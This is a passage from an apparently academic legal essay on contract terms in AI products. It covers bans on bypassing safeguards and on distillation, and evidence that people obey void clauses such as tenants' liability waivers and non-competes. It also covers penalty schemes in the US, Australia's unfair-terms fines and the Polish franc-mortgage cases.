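Researchers find many of an AI system's flaws by trying to make it misbehave, which usage policies often forbid. Meta's policy for its Llama 3.2 models, for example, prohibited any action to intentionally circumvent safety measures and, as Henderson and Lemley point out, made no exception for good-faith research. Such a term might lead a university researcher to abandon a project, but a criminal with a downloaded copy would ignore it. Henderson and Lemley also report that companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results.

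The US Consumer Review Fairness Act protects an individual customer's "performance assessment" of a product as well as ordinary reviews. A standard-form term that stopped a ChatGPT subscriber from publishing test results would therefore probably be void, unless the results revealed trade secrets or fell under another exception. However, the act does not give the subscriber permission to bypass safeguards to get those results.

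In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbours, meaning promises that protect people who meet certain conditions. In the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow rules on disclosing flaws. The technical one would protect those researchers from losing their accounts. An invalidity rule could provide similar legal protection by making a testing ban unenforceable against these researchers, although they might still worry about other laws. It could not protect their accounts, because a developer can close an account without an enforceable clause.

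In October 2024 the US Copyright Office removed some of this uncertainty. It declined to exempt AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks because, in its view, getting round a model's safeguards does not violate the ban. The US still has no general statute that protects people who test AI models. In the EU, developers that sign the safety chapter of the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. The code is voluntary and mainly helps evaluators whom the developer has accepted, so a student with an ordinary account may get no protection from it.

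### Which clauses protect outsiders?

These cases suggest two questions for a legislature or judge deciding whether to enforce a clause that limits what people may do: who would be worse off if everyone ignored the clause, and does it forbid more than is necessary to protect those people?

| Clause | Who is worse off if people ignore it? | Does it forbid too much? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sexual images of real people without consent | The people in the images | No | Enforce |
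| No mass surveillance of Americans | The people under surveillance | Disputed, since some surveillance is lawful | Enforce if the buyer agreed to it |
| No reporting of catastrophic risks by staff | The company | Yes | Void |
| No bypassing of safeguards | Outsiders if a criminal does it, mainly the company if a researcher does | Yes, because it covers good-faith research | Enforce, except against good-faith testers |

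A company will often give a safety reason for a clause that protects its profits, so judges would need evidence beyond the stated purpose. One useful clue is whether the company would drop the clause for money. Anthropic kept its two bans despite an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, which suggests that it cared about more than revenue. The clue is imperfect because Anthropic relaxed its other limits for military customers. That could mean those limits were partly commercial, or that a government with its own security controls poses different risks from an anonymous subscriber.

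Courts would also often be unable to simply enforce or reject a confidentiality term as a whole, because the same term can cover both harmful and helpful disclosures. An employee might publish instructions for evading a model's safeguards, which would harm outsiders, or tell the attorney general that the safeguards do not work, which would help them. SB 53 handles this by listing who may receive a report, which makes the rule narrow but easy to apply. A judge using the two questions without a statute would have less guidance, and employees could not be sure in advance that they were protected.

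### A ban on building competing models

Many of the terms Henderson and Lemley collected ban using a model's answers to build a rival. OpenAI's terms prohibited using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had similar terms. These bans target distillation, in which a developer collects many of a stronger model's answers and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. Stanford researchers used distillation in 2023 to build Alpaca, a small model that behaved much like ChatGPT.

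If everyone ignored a ban on distillation, the company that wrote it would be the first to lose. There is also a safety argument for the ban, because a distilled model may copy dangerous abilities without the safeguards, and it reduces the lead of developers that spend heavily on safety. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train on Claude's answers, citing missing safeguards as one reason for concern.

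This argument justifies a much narrower clause. A ban on all competing models stops a university that wants to build a safer model as well as a company that plans to remove every safeguard. It also covers the use of answers about cooking or grammar, which could hardly make a rival dangerous. Meta's Llama 2 licence prohibited using the model's output to improve other language models, but a year later its Llama 3.1 licence allowed this and required the new model's name to begin with "Llama". Since Meta exchanged the restriction for free advertising, it was probably not relying on it for safety.

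The ban therefore fails on the second question, and a court should be willing to refuse to enforce it. A clause against distilling a model's knowledge of biological weapons, or against training on its answers in order to remove safeguards, would pass.

Existing law also suggests that bans on using a model's outputs to build competing models may be unenforceable, but it does not settle the matter. Henderson and Lemley think these bans are the AI terms most likely to fail, because they come closest to creating a copyright by contract and may also break competition law. They add that developers who defend their own training on other people's work as fair use are in a weak position to object when others train on their models' outputs. But since a 2020 decision of the California Supreme Court, the state's broad statute against agreements not to compete does not automatically void restrictions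 between businesses. Judges instead weigh a restriction's harm to competition against its benefits, and OpenAI could argue that safety is one of those benefits.

Refusing to enforce the ban would change less than either side might expect. OpenAI could still close the accounts of anyone it caught distilling its models. The ban would not bind a rival that found the answers in a public dataset anyway, because that rival never agreed to it. Not enforcing the ban would mainly help people who use the service under their own names, such as academics and small companies, who could publish a model trained on its answers without fearing a lawsuit.

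## Whether people still obey void clauses, and what penalties add

A company loses almost nothing by leaving a void waiver in its contract. A customer who believes the waiver never complains, and if another customer sues, the judge usually ignores the waiver. Kuklin (1988), in *On the Knowing Inclusion of Unenforceable Contract and Lease Terms*, wrote that the temptation arises because "little may be lost and much might be gained". Kuklin also cited a survey of two years of court decisions, in which landlords lost more than 60% of the cases over their standard leases but kept using them.

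A void clause can still deter people who do not know that it is unenforceable. If this effect is large, many injured users would give up their claims even if courts refused to enforce every liability cap in the AI industry. Researchers have measured the effect mainly among tenants and employees, whose contracts often contain terms that the law plainly forbids.

### Tenants who read a void clause

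Furth-Matzkin (2017), in *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, found at least one unenforceable term in 51 of 70 residential leases from the Boston area. Sixteen excused the landlord from liability that Massachusetts law does not let landlords exclude. Hoffman and Strezhnev (2022), in *Leases as Forms*, studied about 170,000 Philadelphia leases that landlords had filed in eviction cases. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, reports that more than half of those outside the housing-subsidy rules contained an unenforceable term. These terms were more common in expensive leases in richer parts of the city. Many landlords had apparently copied the same forms, so not all of them were trying to mislead tenants.

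Few people read a contract before signing it, but they may read it after something goes wrong. Furth-Matzkin also surveyed 200 Massachusetts tenants, most of whom said the lease was their main source of information about their rights. Of those who had experienced a problem with their rental, 51% had looked at the lease because of it.

Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, ran three experiments on how void clauses affect tenants who read them. In the first, 397 Massachusetts residents imagined renting a flat in Boston and signed one of three leases. One lease accepted the landlord's liability for negligence, one excluded it (a clause that is void under state law), and one did not mention it. Participants then read that the landlord had ignored a leaking roof for two months and that rain had damaged their television, which would cost $200 to repair.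 In the second experiment, 105 people had to work out whether the landlord had to pay for the repair. They could use any resources they liked, and a correct answer doubled their pay. In the third, some of the 405 participants read a short explanation of the law before answering.

| Response | Lease accepts liability | Lease has no clause | Lease has the void clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay for the repair without contacting the landlord | 2% | 16% | 23% |
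| Thought the landlord had to pay | 89% | 72% | 32% |
| Thought so after searching the web | 87% | 73% | 52% |
| Would pay for the repair even after learning the law | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The void clause did harm mainly by misleading people. It also made them less likely to search the web. Of those who read it, 57% searched, compared with 91% of those whose lease had no clause on liability. But the second experiment had only about 35 people for each lease, and most of those who searched spent ten minutes or less doing so.

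The first row matters most for anyone drafting a law. Removing the void clause alone would have reduced the share of tenants who gave up only from 23% to 16%, while a clause accepting liability reduced it to 2%. A legislature that wants AI users to bring claims should consider making companies state users' rights in the contract as well as delete the cap.

The participants in these experiments answered a paid survey about an imaginary television. A real tenant facing a larger loss might try harder to find out the law, but might also keep quiet for fear of annoying the landlord, so it is hard to say whether the experiments overstate or understate the effect.

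### Workers who turn down jobs

Evidence about real decisions comes from non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a rival after they leave. California has voided them since 1872. *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) surveyed 11,505 workers and estimated that 18% had a non-compete at the time and 38% had agreed to one at some point. The clauses were common even in states where courts will not enforce them. A worker in California was as likely to have one as a worker in Florida, where courts often do.

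Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) used the same survey in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*. They found that workers with a non-compete changed jobs less often, and that those who did move were more likely to join a company that did not compete with their old one. Both patterns appeared whether or not the state enforced the clause. About 40% of workers with a non-compete said it had been a factor in turning down a competitor's offer, and this share differed little with state law.

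Employers may give these clauses mostly to people who would have stayed anyway. Starr and his co-authors ran further checks that support a causal effect, but a survey cannot rule out that explanation entirely. Evidence from Washington State also supports an effect. The state voids non-competes for workers who earn less than $100,000 a year, so an employer that wanted to enforce the clause in court could raise a $99,000 salary slightly to make it enforceable. Hiraiwa, Lipsitz and Starr looked for a cluster of salaries just above the threshold and found none, which suggests that the clause is useful to employers mainly because workers believe it binds them.

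Telling tenants the law nearly solved this problem in Furth-Matzkin's third experiment, where only 5% of those with the void clause still gave up. It worked less well with employees in Prescott and Starr's *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024). Learning that the clause was unenforceable changed what employees believed and planned to do, but the clause still affected whether they would take a new job. One likely reason is that an employee who knows the law can still fear a lawsuit, which is expensive even for the winner. A tenant who asks for $200 or a chatbot user who asks for a refund runs much less risk.

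Disclosure can even backfire. The main study is Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms* (2017), which Newman and Sawicki cite for its finding that disclosing an unenforceable term made people more likely to think it was enforceable. Her participants were also reluctant to go to court over a clause in their contract even when she asked them to assume it was legally doubtful. A rule that made AI companies display a $100 cap in large type could therefore make users less likely to challenge a void cap.

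### What lawyers say about void waivers

Cheng, Guttel and Procaccia examined how organisations use these terms in *Unenforceable Waivers* (2023). They found liability waivers for classical concerts, for volunteering at a cancer charity and for a dog show at a public library. Some organisations kept using a waiver after a court had refused to enforce it in a case against them. One law firm gave its clients a model waiver for children with a note that such waivers "are simply of no validity". The firm thought the document might still have a psychological value, because it would deter some parents from suing.

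This is good evidence that some lawyers recommend void terms on purpose, but it does not show how many parents give up. Others may keep void terms out of carelessness, or because one form for all 50 states is cheaper than several.

### Would chatbot users behave in the same way?

None of these researchers tested people who use AI products, and no later study seems to have done so. There are reasons to expect a smaller effect among these users. In an older survey, 57% of tenants said they had read their lease thoroughly before renting. Hardly anyone opens a chatbot's terms, so a clause there would deter few people. Tenants may also obey a void clause to avoid offending their landlord, a concern that chatbot users don't have. Someone who has lost money can ask a chatbot whether the cap is valid, which takes less effort than a web search. Nobody has measured how good the answers are, though,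 and the chatbot may belong to the company that the user is thinking of suing.

A company can bring a void clause to a user's attention when it matters, by quoting it in reply to a complaint. *Consumer Contracts in Action* (Furth-Matzkin, 2021) describes a study in which testers took undamaged goods back to shops. Many shops accepted returns that their written policies let them refuse, some only after a formal complaint. An AI company could likewise quietly refund users who argued and keep applying its void liability cap to everyone who believed it was binding. Furth-Matzkin cites research suggesting that poorer customers are less likely to complain, so they would probably lose the most.

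Even a small effect can benefit a company. Suppose the hypothetical chatbot company's system costs 1,000 users $2,000 each, and its void cap deters seven more victims in every hundred than a contract with no cap would, the same gap as in the television experiment. The company would face 70 fewer claims, saving it up to $140,000 a year. Keeping the clause costs nothing, so the company has no financial reason to remove it.

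### Charging the company for the clause

Wilf-Townsend proposes prohibiting clearly unenforceable terms in contracts that a company offers to large numbers of people, and penalizing their use whether or not anybody has sued.

Wilf-Townsend's main argument is that a company can find out whether a clause is valid more cheaply than its users can. The company already employs lawyers, needs to ask them only once, and can spread the cost over all its customers. If a review costs $20,000 and the company has a million users, that is two cents per user. If every user paid a lawyer $200 for the same answer, they would spend $200 million in total. In practice, most would ask nobody, and some would act on a false belief. He adds that a company that falsely advertised its product's safety features could be liable for deceiving people. The same company can write in its contract that it is never liable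 for injuries, which may be just as false, and pay no penalty.

A penalty also has drawbacks. Companies would spend more on lawyers, might abandon unusual but lawful terms, and could be punished for clauses that never misled anyone. Wilf-Townsend therefore limits the rule to terms that were clearly unenforceable when the company wrote the contract. He also exempts negotiated contracts. He would measure a company's size by its customers instead of its employees, so the rule would cover a tiny app company with 100,000 users. A business that copied its form from a trade association would still be responsible for offering it.

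Restricting the penalty to clearly void terms makes the proposal fairer but much less useful against AI companies' terms. In California, a liability cap that applies to wilful injury has been clearly void since the sauce decision of 2025. A $100 cap on claims for ordinary carelessness is not clearly void, because its validity depends on whether it is unconscionable or whether the service affects the public interest, and judges can reasonably disagree about both. The penalty would not apply to this second cap, which matters most to injured users, until a legislature banned it in plain words. The AI LEAD Act would ban unreasonable limits on liability and let people sue over their inclusion, but "unreasonable" is not a clear standard either.

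Companies also often write that a limit applies only as far as the law allows. A lawyer can argue that such a clause is never unenforceable, because it applies only where it is lawful, but an ordinary reader cannot tell how much of the limit applies. A penalty statute would have to say that this wording is no excuse, or companies would add it to avoid the penalty.

### How large a penalty?

Cheng, Guttel and Procaccia would have judges add punitive damages when an injured person defeats a void waiver. If three people each suffer a $10,000 injury and only one sues, that person would receive $10,000 in compensation and $20,000 in punitive damages, so that the company pays for all three injuries. In general, the company should pay

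total award = loss ÷ share of victims who sue

If each of the chatbot company's victims lost $2,000 and 20% of them claimed, each award would be $10,000, of which $8,000 would be punitive. If only 2% claimed, each award would be $100,000, with punitive damages 49 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the compensation, so the method stops working when fewer than about one victim in ten sues. Someone must also estimate how many victims stayed silent, which is difficult when a void clause is the reason for their silence. A company could also avoid the award by settling with the few people who do sue.

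Wilf-Townsend prefers a fixed sum set by statute and enforced mainly by public officials. These officials would not have to prove who gave up a claim because of the clause, and arbitration agreements do not bind them. The sum must be large enough to deter companies. If a void cap saves a company $140,000 a year and the authorities catch one company in five, the penalty has to exceed $700,000 for each year of use. But a flat $1,000 for each of a million users comes to $1 billion, which is excessive for a clause that most of them never saw. A legislature could avoid penalties that are too small or too large by setting a maximum and letting the judge consider how many people the clause probably affected.

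Housing law provides an older example. Under a 1972 uniform act that many states have adopted in some form, a tenant can recover up to three months' rent if the landlord deliberately uses a term that the landlord knows the law prohibits. Iowa's highest court held in 2017 that knowingly inserting the term is enough, even if the landlord never tries to enforce it. However, it is hard to prove that the landlord knew, and the tenant must first discover that the term is prohibited.

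### Using the laws that already exist

Wilf-Townsend considers three ways to reach a similar result without new legislation.

Consumer-protection law is the most promising source of penalties. Every state prohibits deceptive business practices, and some courts have applied these laws to void terms. In *People v. McKale* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that a mobile-home park could deceive its tenants merely by making them acknowledge rules that it had no power to enforce. Massachusetts's highest court reached a similar result about a lease in 1985. But many of these laws require private claimants to show harm, and in 2009 the California Supreme Court rejected the argument that having an unconscionable term in one's contract is damage in itself. Attorneys general usually don't have to show harm, so a state could bring such a case against an AI company now if it could point to a clearly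 void term.

Lawyers' ethics rules are a second possibility. A 1980 draft of the American Bar Association's model rules would have barred lawyers from drafting agreements with legally prohibited terms, but the final version left this out. California's state bar recently considered a similar opinion and dropped it. Disciplinary bodies have too little money to pursue such cases, and a lawyer could easily avoid the rule by telling the client that a clause is void and that nothing will happen if the client uses it, since the client can then add it without the lawyer's help.

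Finally, judges could create a new duty, such as an implied promise by the company that the terms in its form are valid. They did something comparable in the 1960s and 1970s, when they began to read into leases a promise that the home was fit to live in. Courts have shown little interest in inventing such promises since.

### Penalising combinations, or ignoring the form

Newman and Sawicki want penalties for a different reason. Voiding one clause in an AI company's terms often achieves little because the remaining clauses still block the claim. They therefore suggest that legislatures void the worst terms and also penalise companies that use several one-sided terms together. The penalty could be a fine, a presumption that the company is liable, or both.

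This would reach much further than Wilf-Townsend's proposal, and it is harder to justify. His penalty applies when a company misstates the law, whereas Newman and Sawicki's could punish a company for combining a forum clause, a class-action waiver and a damages cap that are each enforceable. The combination may well do more harm than a single void clause, but the company needs to know in advance which combinations are unlawful, and all 86 products in the survey have several one-sided terms. A statute could list the unlawful combinations, such as any liability cap below a stated amount in a contract that also bars class actions. Newman and Sawicki present their ideas as a starting point and leave such details open.

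Hoffman's draft law, which denies force to most written forms in consumer deals under $100, avoids the need to examine each clause. People could learn it more easily than the law on negligence waivers, because a newspaper could explain it as "Nothing you click for less than $100 binds you." But the forms would not disappear, and as with any other invalidity rule, people who hadn't heard of it might still obey the void terms. The law's effect would also depend heavily on whether a $20-a-month subscription counted as a $20 deal or a $240 one.

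### Australia's fines

Australia has tried voiding unfair terms both without and with penalties. From 2010 its courts could declare an unfair term in a standard-form consumer contract void, but they could not fine the company for using it. In 2022, for example, the Federal Court declared 38 terms in Fujifilm's small-business contracts void, and no penalty followed. Since 9 November 2023, it has been illegal for a company to propose, apply or rely on an unfair term in a standard-form consumer or small-business contract. The maximum penalty is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit the company gained, or, if the court cannot determine the benefit, 30% of its turnover during the breach. Each unfair term counts as a separate breach.

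Australia's penalties apply to all unfair terms, not only the clear cases. A term is unfair if it causes a significant imbalance between the parties, goes beyond what the company reasonably needs to protect its legitimate interests, and would harm the other side. A $100 cap on liability in a chatbot's terms could be unfair under this test, and the regulator could ask for a fine without waiting for a user to be injured. A company may not know that its term is unfair until a judge decides, but the judge can take this into account when setting the fine.

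The best test of whether penalties work would be to count unfair terms in Australian contracts before and after November 2023, but no one seems to have done this yet. Australia's law shows that a country can penalise unfair terms across its whole economy, but it provides little evidence so far of how companies respond.

### Polish mortgages

In Poland, invalidity alone cost banks a lot of money. During the 2000s, several hundred thousand Poles took out mortgages tied to the Swiss franc because the interest was lower than on zloty loans. A franc cost about two zlotys in mid-2008 and more than four by early 2015, so many borrowers owed more in zlotys than they had borrowed. Their contracts typically let the bank convert payments at an exchange rate it set itself, and borrowers argued that this term was unfair.

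In *Dziubak* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that Polish judges could not use general principles of national law to fill the gap left by an unfair term. If the mortgage could not survive without the term, and the borrower accepted the consequences, the whole contract was invalid. Judges can sometimes replace an unfair term to save a contract, but only to protect the consumer from losing it, so this exception did not help the banks when borrowers wanted the contract to end.

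Suppose a couple borrowed 300,000 zlotys, then worth 150,000 francs. They have repaid 320,000 zlotys and still owe 80,000 francs, now worth 360,000 zlotys. If the contract is void, each side returns what it received. The bank owes the couple 20,000 zlotys and their remaining debt disappears, leaving them 380,000 zlotys better off. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that banks could not charge borrowers for having used the money in the meantime, so the bank in effect made an interest-free loan. Poland's financial regulator had estimated that such a ruling would cost the banks about 100 billion zlotys, or roughly $24 billion.

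Invalidity had this force for four reasons. Each claim was worth enough for a lawyer to take it on. Well over 100,000 borrowers sued, and law firms advertised for more clients. The courts were willing to hear the cases, and Warsaw set up a special division for them. Judges could not rewrite the term to protect the bank, so the result was close to a penalty.

AI users in Europe have the last of these, since the same rule stops judges from revising a €100 cap. US users do not, and arbitration clauses keep many of them out of court. AI companies have enough customers, but most customers' losses are too small to interest a lawyer. Annulling the contract would not help either, because a chatbot user would get back only a subscription fee, whereas a borrower whose mortgage is annulled keeps a home. The closest parallel to the Polish cases is serious injury, such as the injuries alleged by the families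 of teenagers, where one claim can be worth millions and removing a $100 cap makes a large difference. For someone who has lost $2,000 to a bad answer, the Polish cases offer little hope, and a public fine like Australia's is more likely to make the company change its terms.

The Polish cases were also too slow to stop the lending, though invalidity compensated the borrowers. New franc lending had largely ended after the 2008 financial crisis, about a decade before the courts made the old mortgages so expensive for the banks.
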